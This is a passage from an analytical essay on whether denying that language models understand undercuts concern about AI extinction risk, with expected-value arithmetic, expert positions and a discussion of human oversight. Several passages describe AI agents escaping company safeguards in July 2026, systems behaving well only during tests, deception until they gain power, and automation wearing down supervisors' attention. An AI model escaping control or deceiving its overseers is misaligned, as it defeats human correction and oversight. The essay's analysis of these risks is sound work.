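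The best official evidence for the distraction claim comes from Britain. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) drew on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. The committee concluded that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It called concerns about existential risk exaggerated and said they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". At the international summit the government hosted in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The government had also committed £400 million to its AI Safety Institute up to the end of the decade, according to UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024). The committee also found that the government was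 too slow to give ordinary regulators the powers and support they needed.

This is the pattern that critics describe, in one government over a few months. But the committee did not show that the institute's money would otherwise have gone to regulators. Much of what it thought the government had neglected was commercial opportunity, such as computing power, skills and university spin-outs. It also wanted more attention to near-term risks, including discrimination. It thought catastrophes, which it defined as more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in financial damage, were unlikely within three years, but it still wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

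The data make it unlikely that concern about extinction generally crowds out attention to present harms, at least in the press and in American state law, but they don't rule out local cases like the British one. Nobody has traced any money or parliamentary time that moved from present harms to extinction risk.

### How the ranking depends on the probability of catastrophe

None of this evidence settles the moral form of step 5, because money that has moved may have moved to a better use. To judge that, one needs some way of comparing the uses. The expected number of deaths from AI measures how large the risk is, but someone with a budget needs to know how much of the risk the budget would remove. Let *p* be the probability of an existential catastrophe, *d* the share of that probability that a given sum of money removes, and *V* the loss if the catastrophe happens. The value of spending the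 sum on existential risk is then

p × d × V.

Count only the eight billion people now alive, and suppose that the sum removes one millionth of the risk. If p is 1%, the sum saves

0.01 × 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 lives

on average. If p is 5%, it saves 400. Now suppose that the same sum, spent on a present harm, would save 100 lives. The present harm comes first for someone who puts the risk at 1%, and second for someone who puts it at 5%. The two options are equal at

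p = 100 / (0.000001 × 8,000,000,000) = 1.25%.

The second of these estimates is not extreme. Carlsmith's first estimate was about 5%, and Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median probability given for outcomes such as human extinction was also 5%.

If p is zero, the product is zero whatever the other numbers are, and any useful work on present harms comes first. Step 5 relies here on step 1, where the denial that language models understand was a reason to put p at or near zero. Without that denial, a critic has to do the comparison.

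Even a critic who thinks the argument from missing understanding is probably right may have to put extinction risk ahead of present harms. Suppose the critic would put p, the probability of catastrophe, at 5% if the argument failed and at zero if it worked. A critic who is 90% sure that it works should put p at 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%. Spending the sum on extinction risk would then save an expected 40 lives, fewer than the 100 saved by spending it on present harms. At 70%, p is 1.5% and the expected number is 120, so extinction risk takes priority. To favor present harms, the critic has to be more than 75% sure that the argument rules out catastrophe. Even certainty about the argument would not bring p down to zero, since it doesn't cover misuse or other kinds of AI system.

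One can assign a low probability to existential catastrophe without denying that language models understand. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) does so from the historical record. It argues that after 60 years nobody had observed AI systems that improve themselves recursively or scheme against their makers, while lost jobs and concentrated power were already visible. It concludes that researchers should give near-term catastrophe a low probability and attend to present risks first. The form of this argument is sound, but the record has since changed, because OpenAI's agents have escaped and AI is increasingly used to build its successors. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) instead challenges the theory behind predictions of catastrophe, and notes that doubts about the leading arguments may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

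*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a crude upper limit of about one in 10 million, the rate of serious accidents per flight in commercial aviation. He argues that the editors could not have been nearly certain enough to dismiss the risk, though he doesn't claim they were wrong about it.

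A familiar objection to this kind of reasoning is called "Pascal's mugging". If a large enough loss outweighs any tiny probability, then anyone can give us a reason to hand over our money by describing a terrible enough disaster. The objection has force when longtermists add future generations to V. If V were a thousand times larger, the two options above would be equal at a p of one in 80,000, and the critic would have to be 99.975% sure that the argument from missing understanding works. Price replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny.

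Price's principle, however, concerns only p and V. It shows when a danger deserves serious attention, but not how much money to spend on it. That also depends on d, and hardly anything is known about d. The table shows how many lives the same sum would save under different assumptions.

| Share of the risk that the sum removes | p = 0 | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million | 0 | 8 | 40 |
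| One in a million | 0 | 80 | 400 |
| One in 100,000 | 0 | 800 | 4,000 |

If spending on present harms would save 100 lives, it is the better choice everywhere in the top row, but in the bottom row only if p is zero. Two people who agree that the risk is 5% can therefore disagree about the budget, and a critic who thinks that nobody knows how to make future AI safer has a good case for prioritizing present harms without any theory of meaning. Some spending on extinction risk might even make matters worse. The *Nature* editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race to develop AI. If a campaign had that effect, its d would be negative, and a higher p would make it more harmful.

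### Justice, and measures that serve both aims

The formula counts lives, but many present harms are not deaths, and there is no agreed way to compare a wrongful arrest with a small reduction in the risk of extinction. The formula also ignores who suffers and who is responsible. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions the habit of ranking existential risk first, without dismissing the risk, and asks whose livelihood is at stake. It gives the example of misinformation in Kenya, where disruption from AI could do more damage than in richer countries. Extinction would kill Kenyans too, so the risk still matters, but the example gives a reason to object when people in rich countries set priorities for everyone.

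Justice can also require the company responsible for a harm to pay for the remedy, so that the remedy doesn't compete with existential risk research for money. If a court orders an AI company to pay its data workers properly, a foundation that funds research on misalignment loses nothing. The question of which cause should take priority applies only to money that could go to either.

Other measures reduce both kinds of harm. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage today's systems do to society may magnify other existential risks. If so, work on present harms also reduces existential risk, and its d is greater than zero. Suppose a programme saves 80 lives directly and also removes one two-millionth of the existential risk. With p at 1%, it is worth 80 + 40 = 120 lives, more than either of the specialised programmes above. With p at 5%,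 it is worth 80 + 200 = 280 lives, more than the programme aimed only at present harms but less than the 400 lives of the programme aimed only at extinction.

Some critics go further and say that such measures are enough. They argue that AI threatens humanity only through people's carelessness, malice or bad judgement, and that there are good reasons to curb these failings anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios of machine takeover. Swoboda and colleagues, who call this the argument from human frailty, reply that knowing which kinds of carelessness matter most may require studying those scenarios. For example, a developer who has never considered that a system might behave well only during tests will not think to check for it.

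The new state laws address both extinction risk and present harms, but only in part. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Such reports would be useful whether the cause was a misaligned system or an ordinary fault. But they would not help a tenant wrongly rejected by a landlord's scoring software, and a law against housing discrimination would do little to stop a power-seeking system. Even if legislators adopted every measure that serves both aims, they would still have to decide how to divide their remaining time between the two.

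## People who accept one half of the argument and reject the other

Bender says the most direct inspiration for "stochastic parrot" was a September 2020 email in which Stuart Russell mentioned "randomized parrots". Russell is also one of the best-known people to warn that AI could escape human control. He feared extinction even though he apparently shared the low opinion of language models that critics later used to argue against that fear.

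Prominent people hold all four combinations of views on whether language models understand and whether existential risk from AI is alarming, so denying that models understand does not settle the question of risk. Geoffrey Hinton told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023 that language models understand, because predicting the next word very well requires it. Wikipedia's *Stochastic parrot* names him among those who have challenged the metaphor, and Fortune (2026) reports that he puts the odds of human extinction at 10% to 20%. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, agrees with Hinton about understanding, but in 2023 he co-wrote an essay arguing that extinction by AI should not be a global priority.

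Bender disagrees with Hinton on both points. She said in an October 2024 interview that a large language model deals in "form only" (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Unsafe AI for Education*). The headline of her August 2023 interview with a Dutch newspaper, listed in Bender's *Media*, quotes her as saying that apocalyptic visions of AI are marketing.

| | Existential risk is a priority | It is not |
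|---|---|---|
| **Models do not understand** | Russell: "randomized parrots" (2020); signed the extinction statement (2023) | Bender: "form only" (2024); apocalyptic visions are marketing (2023) |
| **Models do, or may, understand** | Hinton: they understand (2023); odds of extinction 10% to 20% (Fortune, 2026) | Agüera y Arcas: statistics amount to understanding (2022); extinction is not a global priority (2023) |

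A person can also take the risk seriously without any view on whether language models understand. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed the 2023 extinction statement. Three years later she told Fortune that the probability is "not zero", that anything more precise would be a guess, and that it would be irresponsible not to discuss it.

### Russell's reasons for concern

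Russell's concern about existential risk is older than the language models he compared to parrots. The think tank Brookings traces the current debate to a warning he issued with Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark in 2014, six years before GPT-3, so the warning cannot have been based on what language models understand.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell asks readers to imagine inspecting a program and finding that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity. He argues that learning the program will also be conscious should not change this prediction, because "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters". Understanding is different from consciousness, but the example works equally well for understanding, provided the plan would succeed without it. His argument that a machine may pursue the goal people gave it instead of the one they meant also applies to any sufficiently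 capable planner, whether or not it understands.

His two views are therefore consistent. Someone can regard today's language models as parrots and still expect a different kind of future system to be dangerous. They could even accept that language models are a dead end and conclude only that the danger is further away.

However, two words in an email about the models of 2020 are weak evidence of what Russell thinks about later ones, and by 2023 he was less sure. In talks that year he pointed out that people write for a purpose, such as persuading someone or selling something, so a system that learns to imitate their writing may acquire similar purposes. He said nobody knew whether GPT-4 had done so. If he is right, imitating human writing well enough could itself produce misalignment, so calling a system an imitator gives no reassurance.

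Shanahan and colleagues are a better example than Russell of people who firmly deny that language models have minds but still worry about language models themselves. Their 2023 account describes chatbots as role-players.

### Agüera y Arcas and the checkpoints

Agüera y Arcas wrote his best-known defence of machine understanding after long conversations with LaMDA, the chatbot that Blake Lemoine later declared sentient. In the journal *Daedalus* in 2022, he argued that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". With the last phrase he was replying to the claim that language models lack understanding by definition, which no test could prove wrong. He did not think LaMDA was sentient, and was one of two Google executives who looked into Lemoine's claim and dismissed it.

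He has continued to take machine intelligence seriously. The Stranger (2023) describes him arguing that AI is not simply a tool and that people should not think of it as separate from themselves. He also discussed how language models keep surprising scientists with Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue against prioritising extinction risk in a 2023 essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They write that today's models arguably have "a form of intelligence and understanding of the world", although the models are easy to fool. They then assume, for the sake of argument, that AI will one day be better than people at almost any mental task, and ask how it could kill everyone.

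They argue that one species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or altering its climate or habitat. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and cables. It cannot hunt anyone unless governments give it weapons, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build. To do without humans, it would need automated mines, ships, power stations and chip factories, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Each step towards such an economy is a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene.

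Part of this reassurance depends on the machine understanding its situation. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to protect humans because it would recognise that it needs them, as humans need the plants that produce oxygen. A powerful planner that failed to grasp this might destroy the people who keep it running. This conflicts with Step 2, the premise that only a machine with understanding could cause a catastrophe, because here a lack of understanding would remove a safeguard.

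One of their examples also counts against step 2. In the Late Devonian period, the rapid spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, including many that were presumably more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues use this to show that superior intelligence does not decide which species survives, which is a fair criticism of Russell's comparison between humanity's future and the position of gorillas, which now depend on people to survive. But the example also shows that something without a mind can contribute to a mass extinction.

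The argument from dependence is good evidence that AI could not operate without people in 2023, or for some time afterwards. It is weaker evidence against a permanent loss of human control, which also counts as an existential catastrophe. A system that needed human labour could keep people alive but leave them with no say in their future. It might also persuade people to build its power stations. Richards and colleagues consider this objection and recommend dealing with today's scams and manipulation first. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that the persuasion would fail. In later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI out-persuaded elite debaters.

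On priorities, they compare AI with an asteroid strike, an existential risk on which governments spend little because it is improbable. Astronomers can estimate that probability from craters and surveys of the sky, but there is no comparable record for AI. Their example of conflicting rules is more persuasive. Restricting the open release of models might reduce the chance that one escapes human control, but it could also protect the largest companies from competition and make models harder for outsiders to examine.

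### Slow adoption and human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also give extinction a low priority, but their reasons don't depend on whether a model has a mind. In "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. After a better model is built, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around it. Adoption is even slower in areas where mistakes can kill people.

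Narayanan and Kapoor think people can limit the power they give AI systems even as the systems become more capable. They recommend audits, monitoring and restrictions on what a system can access, and expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They also expect a system that takes instructions too literally to fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with important ones. A system might instead deceive people by behaving well until it has enough power to stop doing so, but they regard this as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

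They also made the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues counts partly against this, since their AI system raised more than professional canvassers did. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is only mildly against one's interests, so the prediction has not clearly failed.

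A more serious difficulty is that slow adoption elsewhere doesn't slow an AI company down. A hospital may take years to approve a new model, while the company that made it can start using it, the day it is ready, to help build the next one. The company also controls its own safeguards, and OpenAI's safeguards failed when its agents escaped in July 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made clear how much their position depends on the speed of AI progress. In November 2025 they published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* with contributors to "AI 2027", a scenario with an ending in which AI wipes out humanity. Both groups agreed that nobody has solved alignment, and that a machine with the full range of human abilities would not be a normal technology if it were built and put to use in the near future. METR's 2026 finding that models are still weak at tasks requiring judgement supports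 Kapoor's view that progress is uneven, but neither the essay nor the finding depends on what models understand.

### The paper's authors since 2023

As language models improved, Bender, Gebru and Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, came to differ in how they used the claim that the models lack understanding. Bender has kept it central to her case, Gebru has relied on it less, and Mitchell has made the models' lack of a mind part of an argument for caution.

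In the 2024 interview, Bender said she would have preferred people to think of the verb "to parrot", since real parrots "undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind". She also said that the phrase means a language model has no inner life. This differs from the 2021 claim, which was about meaning. It also has even less to do with existential risk, because the main arguments about misalignment do not require a program to feel anything.

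By 2026 Bender had conceded that models trained on images have a very thin kind of understanding, but she had also broadened her criticism to the term "artificial intelligence". In her encyclopedia article, she describes it as a marketing term from the start, which researchers used in the 1950s to attract money for unrelated projects. She argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that none of the products sold under it match the "fantastical but ill-defined claims" about what AI is or soon will be.

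If "AI" does not refer to one thing, "existential risk from AI" has no clear subject. This objection would hold even if language models understood every word. But it is mainly an objection to vague wording, and can be answered by describing a particular system and what it can do. Carlsmith's three properties, for example, would be just as worrying in a machine that nobody called intelligent.

One of Bender's examples involves giving up human control. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot named Diella would become a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender replies that if those decisions need judgement, as they almost certainly do, the officials who hand them over are avoiding the work that voters elected them to do. Someone worried about losing control to machines would have the same complaint, though Bender's conclusion is about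 accountability, not extinction. Her ranking of dangers has not changed. When the magazine Gulan asked her in October 2025 about the most urgent security risks of generative AI, suggesting cyberattacks as one possibility, she named "unchecked spills of synthetic text".

Gebru used the appeal to missing minds in her 2022 op-ed with Mitchell, which explained why people might think LaMDA sentient. By March 2023 her institute, DAIR, was emphasising the record of harm. Days before the pause letter, it held *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023) to mark a period in which it said the harms were "only accelerating". Its examples included Lemoine's claim and the exploitation of workers who filtered hateful content. The argument about testing in her 2024 paper with Torres doesn't need the appeal to missing minds. She still puts present harms first, but more of her case now concerns what companies build and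 whom they exploit.

Mitchell has moved furthest towards the subject of control. Her September 2024 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Oversight of AI*, has headings on how training data shape a model's output, how to measure models, foresight and transparency. Five months later, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued against building a whole class of systems.

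Mitchell and colleagues arrange AI systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, a program displays what the model writes. At higher levels, the model's output determines which branch of the program runs, then which tool is used and with what settings, and then whether the program takes another step. A fully autonomous agent, at the highest level, writes and runs its own code beyond limits that people set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with each transfer of control, because errors build on one another and fewer people can stop them. They include loss of life among the risks, and write that complete freedom to create and run code gives a system "the potential to override human control".

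Mitchell and colleagues do not credit AI agents with minds. Philosophers usually explain action by beliefs and desires, and AI agents "are not known to have mental states" of that kind. Mitchell and colleagues infer that the usual philosophical reasons for valuing agency do not offset the added risk. They therefore treat the absence of a mind as another reason not to hand over control, whereas popular versions of the parrot argument treat it as a reason not to worry.

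Their proposal assumes that developers decide how autonomous a system is. The July 2026 escape casts doubt on this, since OpenAI had set limits and its agents got past them. In MIT Technology Review in March 2025, Mitchell and her co-authors had used an older incident as a warning. In 1980, American computers, which understood nothing, falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet nuclear missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

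A common answer to such dangers is to keep a person in charge. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this safeguard weakens with use. An agent produces plans, messages and requests for permission faster than anyone can study them, and users begin approving requests without much attention. Mitchell et al. link this to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails.

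A hypothetical example shows how this could cancel out an improvement in the machine. One agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful, and an alert supervisor catches 95% of the harmful ones. On average

5 × 0.05 = 0.25

harmful actions get through. A better agent makes only one harmful request in 1,000, but its supervisor has stopped paying attention and catches half. Now

1 × 0.5 = 0.5

get through, twice as many as before.

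The position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi takes much of its evidence from other kinds of automation or from early studies of people using chatbots. It is still directly relevant to the two calm positions described above, because Narayanan and Kapoor rely on people to supervise AI, and Richards and colleagues rely on people to act at each checkpoint. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think better design can help, and they recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, training in how to recognise fatigue, rotating supervisors, and regular practice at the underlying work. These measures all take time, and companies buy agents largely to save time.
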